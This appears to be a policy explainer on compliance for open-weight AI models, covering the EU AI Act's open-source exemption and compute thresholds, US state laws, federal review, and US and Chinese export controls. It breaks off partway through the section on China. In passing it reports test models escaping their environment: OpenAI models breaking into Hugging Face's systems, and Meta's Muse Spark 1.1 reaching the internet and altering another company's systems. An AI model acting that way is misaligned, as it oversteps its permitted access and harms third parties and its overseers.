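# How a compliance regime for open-source AI could work across many jurisdictions

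## What an open model release is and why national rules collide over it

A compliance regime for open-source AI is a set of rules, records and checks that lets the people who publish, change and use freely downloadable AI models show that they are obeying the law wherever a model ends up. Product law usually assumes a seller who stays involved after the sale, but someone who publishes a model for download may never learn who took it or in which country it runs. Governments have still written their rules one country at a time. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard even for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model.

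### Weights, downloads and the word "open"

A current AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers gradually, using huge amounts of data, and the finished weights determine how the model responds to any input. Training costs a great deal, but copying the weights costs almost nothing.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). ChatGPT and Claude work this way. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download. People can then run the model locally, on their own machines, or use it through a host, a site or company that stores models for download or runs them for others. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data to change its behavior, for example to make it better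 at Portuguese or tax law. Fine-tuning takes a tiny share of the computing used in the original training.

The hardware needed to run an open model locally depends on the model's size. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte per weight, the files would fill 2.8 terabytes, and running the model takes servers with specialised chips. Other open-weight models fit on a personal device, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

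Many people call all of these models open source, but the term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says users must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes (quoted in Foster, 2025, *Openness in AI and downstream governance*). A model with public weights fails this test if its maker's terms rule out certain uses or users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model releases, lists GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai as open weights with unrestricted use and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B as open weights with restricted use.

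Definitions also differ on whether an open-source model must come with its training data. Outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without its data and training code, so Özcan and colleagues think that "open source" often overstates how transparent a release is. Foster cites critics who call the practice "open washing". The weights matter most for rules about risk, since anyone who has them can run and alter the model even if the data is never released. But the licence still matters in law, because the EU's AI Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from some duties.

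### What the provider gives up

The provider is whoever develops a model and makes it available under its own name. Once the provider publishes the weights, it cannot recall the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows when this happens, because Moonshot released it in stages. On 23 October 2026 the company opened the model to customers through its API and promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. For those twelve days Moonshot could have corrected a fault for every user at once or switched the model off. It lost both options when it posted the weights on Hugging Face, the site where developers usually publish such models. If Moonshot deleted the page today, every downloaded copy would still work, and its owner could still share it.

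The provider also cannot see who uses the model. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's digest of an MIT Technology Review article. Requests to a downloaded copy go only to the machine that holds it, so the provider gets no logs or customer names. Many users want this privacy. Hedlin mentions enterprises that choose open-weight models to keep proprietary data on systems they control. Users can also remove the safeguards that a provider builds into a model.

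A rule that relies on the provider's continuing control stops working once a model's weights are public. In June 2026 the US government prohibited foreign nationals anywhere from accessing Anthropic's most advanced models. Lambert and Xu (2026) feared, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, that this might be the start of wider regulation. Anthropic can block users because it runs those models on its own servers. The provider of an open-weight model that was already public could not have carried out such an order, because it has no list of users and no way to shut off their copies. A government must make any demands of such a provider before publication, and afterwards has to turn to the people who hold copies.

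### One file, five people and three governments

Those people are often in different countries. The case below is invented, but nothing in it is unusual.

| Role | Who and where | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | A developer in Beijing | Trains the model and publishes the weights |
| Host | A US company's download site | Stores the files and serves them to anyone |
| Modifier | A start-up in São Paulo | Fine-tunes the model on medical texts in Portuguese and uploads the new version |
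| Deployer | A chain of clinics in Lisbon | Runs the new version on its own server, inside an advice app |
| End user | A patient in Luanda | Types in questions about symptoms |

The Chinese government can claim authority because the provider works in Beijing, and its 2023 measures on generative AI services cover both open and closed models. The US government can because the host is an American company, subject to US export and sanctions law. Portugal can because the clinics offer the app in the EU, where the AI Act applies wherever the model's maker is based. Each government is regulating a company or an activity on its own territory, so none is overreaching, but the same file, or a version derived from it, passes through all three. Brazil and Angola could also have claims.

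Usually a developer can satisfy all such claims. If three authorities want three sets of documents about one model, producing them is slow and expensive but possible. But if the Portuguese regulator, after a complaint, demanded the original test results, and China forbade the developer to send them abroad, the developer could not obey both, however good its paperwork. Lawyers would call this a strict conflict.

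Or suppose that the US government orders the host to take the model down, and the host complies. The clinics in Lisbon would notice no change, because their copy is on their own server. The order would be lawful, but it would remove the model from only one website, and the patient in Luanda would still get answers from the model.

### Licences, attestations, provenance records and downstream duties

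A regime that has to work under these conditions can use four tools.

A licence is the private terms on which a rights holder lets others use a model. It comes with the file, so it is the only one of the four that every downloader is sure to see. It is meant to tell downloaders what they may do and to give the rights holder grounds to sue those who go further, though the rights holder has to find them first. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but the models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work. Özcan and colleagues use this case to argue that such terms are often hard to enforce.

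A licence is easily confused with a permit, because export law uses the word "licence" for both. A permit is a government's permission for an exporter to export or publish something. Acting without one is an offence against the state, whereas breaking a licence is normally a dispute between private parties. The developer in Beijing can give the whole world a generous licence and still need a permit to publish, and a permit gives the start-up in São Paulo no right to change the model.

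An attestation is a signed statement by a person, an organisation or a secure chip that a fact about a model is true, for example that a named laboratory ran a named test on this exact version. It is meant to let one authority rely on a check that someone else has already made. The check happens before release, so the provider's later loss of control does not affect it. But an attestation applies only to the version tested, so the Beijing developer's does not cover the model once the start-up in São Paulo has fine-tuned it.

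Provenance records deal with that break by listing who made a model, what they made it from, and what has changed since. With them, the clinics or their regulator can trace the app's model back to the Beijing release and see which tests still apply. The records work as long as people keep them honestly, but anyone can rename a file and delete its history.

Downstream duties are legal obligations on modifiers, deployers and hosts. They are meant to assign monitoring, reporting and correction to those who can still do them. The clinics, for example, can switch off their app, which the developer in Beijing cannot do. These duties work much better on organisations with an address and a reputation than on a person running a model alone at home.

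### Who publishes the strongest models, and how far behind they are

How much this matters depends on what the freely available models can do. In late 2026 the strongest of them are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached its score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leader with 337 points, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was released on 1 December with 323 points, 175 days behind. Earlier releases were 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3) behind, so on this measure the lag at launch has varied without steadily shrinking. Raschka notes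 that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Governments worry in particular about models that can break into computer systems, and general benchmark scores are a poor guide to that ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it directly, and its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

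The institute compared two candidates for the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models that performed about as well, and measured the gap as the time between release dates. One part of the testing used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from those a technically minded non-specialist could manage to those that normally require ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months before its release. V4-Pro matched one from five months before its release.

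The other part used simulated computer networks that a model has to attack unaided from start to finish. The main one has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest closed model even in its day. The headline range thus fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far V4-Pro lags. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they rest on fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders. However, the testers did little to get the best out of the open-weight models and think they slightly underestimated them. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run, with one long network run costing about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

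Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis, reached a similar estimate using a different index and a newer model, GLM-5.3. But a gap in months can hide a wide gap in ability when closed models have just improved sharply, as they did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On the same 32-step network, NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Open models have since made a similar improvement. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's newer model matched a closed model from June on three new networks, and concluded that the gap in months had broadly held.

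### Why both closing and keeping the door open have serious advocates

The argument for restricting release starts from that gap. AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available to everyone without the same safeguards. The less time defenders have, the more harm a hasty release can do, and nobody can take a release back. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish advanced weights only if there is credible evidence that the developers can mitigate the risks, and they warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as proof of safety. In September 2026 Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it.

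Defenders of open models give different reasons for openness. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor*, says the clearest is to prevent a mass concentration of power. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, makes the case for activists who live under authoritarian governments. AISI itself lists private hosting, low running costs and safety research that needs the weights. It also counts as a benefit that a provider cannot alter or withdraw a model others depend on, though the inability to recall a model is central to the case for caution.

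Few of the main companies want an outright ban on open-weight models. When Washington considered limits on them in July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter in opposition, which OpenAI and Google signed late, after people noticed their absence. Anthropic did not sign but also opposes blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Masnick (2026) replied on the blog Techdirt that Anthropic's position would ban everything that makes such models good. The dispute is largely about the conditions for releasing models, which a compliance regime would set.

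Evidence from actual use is still thin. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued in the autumn that GLM-5.3 was as capable as the model that caused alarm in April, and that there was little public sign of harm more than a month after its release. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which people named "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. This is alarming, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. The wave of disclosures is hard to interpret because it counts flaws that somebody found and reported, which is what defenders are supposed to do.

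A government acting alone can also restrict open models only within its own jurisdiction. Hedlin argues against an American ban because Chinese open-weight models would keep spreading in other countries, and the United States would be proposing common safety rules for a kind of model it no longer made.

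## Finding which countries' rules reach a release

Before publishing a model, a provider has to find out whose rules apply. Most AI laws attach to a few facts about a release, and a provider can go through them in order, as can a regulator deciding whether it has a claim:

1. Where the provider has its seat. The home government can reach the company itself, whoever downloads the model.
2. Where people can get the model. A public download page is open to nearly every country at once, so the answer is usually "everywhere" unless the provider blocks some visitors.
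3. Where people use the model or its output. Some laws reach a company abroad because someone at home received what its product generated.
4. Whether the model or the company passes a threshold, such as an amount of computing, a level of revenue, a number of users or an official finding of risk.

Location determines whether a law can apply to a release, and how much of the law applies depends mostly on thresholds. Privacy, copyright and criminal law also apply, usually without any threshold, and export law needs a separate check.

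### How a download puts a model on the EU market

The EU's AI Act takes the most work to check because it reaches furthest and has an explicit exemption for open-source models. It treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model is the trained model itself, which others can build into many products. An AI system is a working product, such as the Lisbon clinics' advice app. Article 2, in the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies outside the EU, such as a foreign chatbot company, if people in the EU use the output of their systems. A developer that publishes only weights is covered if it has placed a model on the EU market.

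Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market if people in the EU can download it. The provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the site that stores it. So the Beijing developer can come under the Act without an office, customer or sale in Europe. The words "commercial activity" may exempt a hobbyist, but the Commission's examples do not show who would qualify. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission enforces this part of the Act and will base its enforcement on them.

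A developer can try to keep a release outside the EU's rules. Suppose it supplies a model to a firm in Brazil, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Portugal. The European Commission treats the developer as the model's provider unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU. If it has, the Brazilian firm becomes the provider and takes on duties it may not have the information to fulfil. It is less clear whether a sentence in a licence is enough to exclude the EU if people there can still download the model.

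The Act also covers only models with a wide range of abilities. Since nobody can list those abilities in advance, the Commission uses training compute as a proxy, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly the amount used for a model with a billion weights, and can generate language, or images or video from text. This test can give the wrong answer, in which case the model's coverage depends on its actual abilities. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is outside the rules even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train.

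The EU's rules for general-purpose AI also exclude models still in research and development. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026 were still being tested. For an open-weight model, this exclusion ends on the day the model is published.

### What the open-source exemption lifts, and which licences forfeit it

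Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that acts on their behalf.

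A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documentation, the information for downstream firms and the representative. The European Commission's reasons are that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing the weights, the architecture and information on use already makes a model fairly transparent. The provider still needs the copyright policy and the training summary, because publication reveals little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

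The provider must publish all three to qualify. The usage information has to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its abilities and limitations, and what others need to build it into a product. The clinics in Lisbon can still learn about an exempt model, but only from what its developer has published. Because the exemption also removes the requirement for a representative, the Commission may have no one in Europe to write to about a model from Beijing.

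The licence has to let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model. In the Commission's reading, a provider loses the exemption if its licence

- allows only research or non-commercial use,
- forbids people to pass the model on,
- requires a further licence from companies above a certain number of users, or
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A provider also loses the exemption if it charges indirectly, for example by making people buy support before they get the model, or by offering the model only on its own site behind a fee or advertisements. Collecting personal data from downloaders also counts as charging unless the data serves only the model's security, so a provider could lose its exemption by using a download form to build a sales mailing list. Providers may ask to be credited, require others to share under the same terms, and sell optional support or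 premium versions. They may also check users' identities, as long as they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

It is harder to tell whether a licence with safety clauses qualifies for the exemption. The Commission's guidelines allow terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and based on objective criteria. The Open Source Initiative's definition is stricter, because it requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. The allowance is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the same guidelines, which rules out any limit on use beyond requirements to give credit and share on the same terms. A provider with a narrow ban on weapons work can probably keep the exemption, but one that forbids a long list of uses will probably have to defend its claim to it.

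### Why the exemption ends for models with systemic risk

None of this relief applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risks are dangers, specific to the most capable models, that could seriously harm health, safety, security or society and spread widely through products built on those models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can add models below that threshold.

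The exemption does not cover this class of models because it is justified mainly by transparency. Publishing a model's weights reveals a good deal about it but does not make it less able to help someone attack a hospital's network. Providers in this class must test their models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. They must also meet all the ordinary duties, whatever their licence.

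These duties last for the model's whole life, but the provider of an open-weight model has to do most of its risk reduction before release. The European Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as a reason to exclude a model from the class.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model's training compute will pass 10^25 FLOP, which can be before training ends. The total includes the provider's fine-tuning and any compute it uses to generate private training data, even data it later discards. It excludes testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose answers are used to teach the new one (distillation). A developer could keep a distilled model below the threshold even if much of its ability comes from a parent far above it. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%.

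A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but it has to prove this, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. More providers may want to make this argument as more models pass the threshold. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, cited an Epoch AI count of 25 models above it in February 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens more within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, despite requests from experts and EU governments. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*.

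### What the 2026 AI Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Omnibus did not change the open-source exemption. The European Commission's *Article 53* page marks passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and none are marked in this article.

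The new bans matter more to people who publish image models. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans apply to open-source systems too, because Article 2(12) exempts those systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban or trigger the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Osborne notes that the exemption therefore covers only minimal-risk systems, which had no duties anyway.

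A provider can break the ban without intending such images if its system foreseeably produces them and it has not taken reasonable precautions. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) make some allowance for open releases. Providers have to consider foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no "significant technical modification". When they learn of abuse, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how they distributed the system. A court may have to decide whether removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which can be quick and cheap, is a significant modification.

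### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order providers to reduce risks or recall a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is itself grounds for a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A recall could remove an open-weight model from its download page but would not affect existing copies. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

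The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the Office. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not give Euractiv the recipients' names. 虎嗅网 reports that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The publicly named companies mainly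 sell access to closed models, so there is no public sign yet of how the Commission will treat an open-weight provider outside Europe.

Such a case may begin with a complaint. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets firms that build on a model report its provider, and the AI Office has opened separate tools for the public and for whistleblowers. National enforcement lags behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for supervising AI systems, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). This delay matters for the clinics in Lisbon because national authorities, rather than the AI Office, will supervise most companies that use AI systems.

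### State laws in the United States

In the United States, the binding rules on advanced models come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Compute the same developer later uses to fine-tune the model counts towards the total. A developer must publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys the model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

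SB 53 has no exemption for open models. Its definition of deployment covers making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes releasing weights. Its definition of a developer does not depend on where the developer is, though California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets or business in the United States.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. 虎嗅网 points out that either developing or deploying a model can trigger the Illinois law, although the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment.

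The revenue threshold has an odd effect on open models. A company that gives its model away may earn little from it, so it could release a model as capable as a rich competitor's with far less paperwork. Legislators had reasons to spare small firms, which can't afford compliance departments, but a model's danger does not depend on its maker's income.

### The federal review that leaves open models out

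The US federal government has its own voluntary review of models before release. In August 2026, AFP relayed an Axios report that officials would review only closed models (*Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, Digital Journal, 2026). Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the White House did not plan to publish the review framework and describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies. Others think it also covers Chinese models.

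In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the Georgetown academic Mark MacCarthy (2026) opposes leaving these models out of the review. MacCarthy argues that publishing weights is a business decision that does not change a model's risks in ordinary use. For example, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during security testing and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less because more people will have it.

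Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards removed, and so learn what the public is about to receive. This is a better reply than MacCarthy's to the common objection that testing open models is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy argues that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation. That is the weakest part of the case, because a closed provider can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer.

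Another objection is that a ban on a model that failed its review would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy answers that most people need a download site or a rented server to use a large model, and US law reaches the companies that provide them. MacCarthy sees servers and firms abroad as the harder problem, and would require foreign and domestic models to pass the same review before entering the US market, using that requirement as leverage for an agreement with China. A ban would make a dangerous model less convenient to get, which would help somewhat against casual misuse but much less against a foreign intelligence service.

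### China and South Korea

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. A service that can sway public opinion needs a security assessment, and its operator must file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures have no computing threshold. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. The Beijing developer therefore falls under them mainly because of its app for Chinese users, rather than the upload to a foreign site.

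South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also covers activity abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Companies must tell people when a product uses generative AI. Heavier safety duties start at 10^26 FLOP. Foreign companies with large revenues or many Korean users must appoint a local representative. The Act has no general exemption for open models.

### The thresholds side by side

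| Law | Trigger | Threshold | Exemption for open releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Making a model available in the EU, including by download | About 10^23 FLOP, and able to generate language, images or video | Yes, but the copyright policy and training summary remain |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | The same | Above 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | None |
| California SB 53 | Training or deploying a frontier model | Above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million revenue | None |
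| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developing or deploying a frontier model, with a link to New York | Above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developing or deploying a frontier model | Large frontier developers | None reported |
| US federal review | Voluntary | Not public | Open-weight models reportedly left out |
| China's 2023 measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | None, with more duties for services that can sway opinion | None |
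| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Activity affecting the Korean market or users | 10^26 FLOP for safety duties | None |

Suppose the Beijing developer publishes two text models on the American download site, both under a licence that allows any use. One took 8×10^24 FLOP to train and the other took 3×10^25.

For the smaller model, the EU requires the developer to have a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. If the developer added a clause requiring companies with more than 100 million users to buy a licence, it would also need the documentation, the information for downstream firms and a representative in Europe. If the training compute estimate of 8×10^24 has an error of 30%, the true figure could be 1.04×10^25, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. Further training by the developer also counts towards the same model, so a large update could take it over the threshold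 later. A modifier's training does not count against the original developer, but a modifier who changes a model enough can become a provider itself.

The larger model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold from the start. Its developer must notify the Commission as soon as it can foresee this, perhaps before training begins, and must meet all the duties whatever the licence. The developer could argue that a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP is no longer among the most advanced. If the Commission agreed, the model would leave the systemic-risk class, and the open-source exemption should then become available.

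Neither model reaches 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for California's and New York's laws and for South Korea's safety duties. The developer would have to use another 7×10^25 FLOP on the larger model, more than twice what it had already used, to bring it under California's law. The Illinois law is unlikely to cover either model if it sets the same threshold. China's measures apply if the developer also runs a public chatbot in China, whichever model the chatbot uses.

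## Clearing export controls before publication

Export law decides whether something may leave a country, so a provider has to settle export questions before uploading anything. The United States and China, where the developers of the strongest models are based, both control technology exports but exempt technology that is already public. In US law, posting weights for anyone to download removes them from the controls, but under rules that China drafted in October 2026, posting the weights of a very large model is itself an export, and the developer needs a permit first.

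### The published exclusion in US law

The Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department enforces, apply to almost anything located in the United States, to American products anywhere, and to some foreign products made with American technology. They therefore cover the Beijing developer's files, at least in principle, when it stores them on an American company's site.

Section 734.3 excludes published information and software from the regulations. Under Section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is published once someone has made it available "to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", such as through public libraries, open conferences or websites that anyone can visit. Lawyers could argue about whether weights are software or technology, but this hardly matters here because the published exclusion covers both.

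A provider can check four things:

1. Whether the model is designed for weapons. If so, it may fall under the State Department's separate arms regulations, whose exemption for public information is narrower.
2. Whether anyone can get the weights. A sign-up form that accepts everybody probably passes, but a list of approved researchers does not.
3. Whether people who have the weights may pass them on. A licence that forbids this can undo the exclusion.
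4. Whether the department has kept control over this kind of file even after publication, as it has for some encryption software.

If the model passes, the provider can publish it without filing an application or notice, or recording who downloads it. An American company that sent its weights privately to Huawei would need a permit, because Huawei is on the department's list of restricted companies. Once the company has published the same weights, Huawei can download them like anyone else.

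The exclusion covers only what the provider has published, not unpublished training code, a stronger version that the company keeps for itself, or private advice from its engineers on how to train a similar model. Developers often want partners to have a model running on launch day, but sending the weights to a foreign partner a week early is an ordinary export because the weights are not public yet. Section 734.7 does protect unpublished work sent to co-authors, reviewers and conference organisers with the intention of publishing it. A commercial hosting partner does not fit easily into that group, so a cautious provider would either wait until launch or check whether the early copy needs a permit.

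The department can also narrow the exclusion by changing its own regulations. It did so in a 2020 rule on 3D-printed guns, which keeps control over files posted online if they are ready to load into a machine that makes the weapon. The reasoning is that such a file works more like a tool than a description of one. The same argument could apply to weights, which a computer can run without anybody understanding them. An exception for weights would probably face a free-speech challenge in court, and it could not control copies already abroad.

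### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The department came closest to controlling weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. US export law sorts controlled items by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the new rule created ECCN 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Companies would have needed a permit to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for firms based in close allies. According to Caixin Global (2025), the rule also covered weights that foreign companies had trained on American chips.

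Published weights stayed exempt from the controls at any model size because the department judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, since there is little point in restricting a model when people can download a better one. This second exemption made American controls depend on what open developers published, including those in China. Each time the best open model improved, more closed models would have become exempt.

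On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it. So 4E091 never held up a release. It is now mainly of interest as a design, because it shows that even officials who thought weights were dangerous enough to control could not find a good reason to control published ones.

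### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the department barred foreigners on 12 June 2026 from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models that Anthropic runs on its own servers. The order came in a letter, and Anthropic responded by switching off both models worldwide. Officials were worried about the models' hacking abilities, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. The department had removed the controls by the time the brief was published on 9 July.

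Anthropic's American customers lost access too, probably because the order restricted access by nationality rather than location. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A hosting company usually knows a customer's address and bank card but not their citizenship, so it cannot easily block only foreign nationals.

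It is still unclear whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model is an export, because the weights stay on the server and the user only sends and receives text. The US Commerce Department advised in 2009 that its regulations do not cover selling computing capacity over a network, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

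The opposing argument is that the department was trying to control an ability, and foreigners benefit from that ability through a website much as they would from a copy of the weights. A second argument is that a model's answers can contain controlled technology, such as working attack code. The second is a better legal argument, but it would justify blocking certain answers rather than all use by foreigners. The question remains open because the department withdrew the order within four weeks.

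The order would have done little to keep the ability itself from foreigners, even if it had stayed in place. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found about as good as Mythos 5 on simulated attacks, became free to download less than five months later.

The two parts of US law also combine to give a developer a reason to publish sooner, even when the department is worried about the model. A company that offers a model through its API and plans to publish the weights later could receive such a letter until it publishes them. Whether the department could order a company not to publish at all is a harder question because of free speech.

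### What China has proposed and what already applies

China's commerce and science ministries jointly issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026 (商务部, 2026). It contains a proposal and a duty, which are easy to confuse.

The proposal would revise the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the catalogue has two parts: technologies that nobody may export, and a much longer list of technologies that need permission. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The ministries took public comments until 15 November. *Beijing's Turn* (2026), by Token Runner, a small news site that read the annex listing the technologies, found no final version on 28 October, and none had been reported by early December, so the revised list still seems to be a draft.

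Anyone who wants to export a technology on the draft list must first register on the commerce ministry's website. This duty took effect on the day of the announcement, covers exports that were already under way, and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Registration is not a permit, and exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

The announcement does not mention publishing models. Registration is required for transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and a change to a foreign owner or controller, and the ministry can add other situations. An open licence lets people abroad use the technology, so publishing a model under one plausibly counts as licensing. Companies seem to read it that way. On 23 October the Chinese developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source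 release and overseas licensing of some of its models. DeepSeek has registered too, according to Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster.

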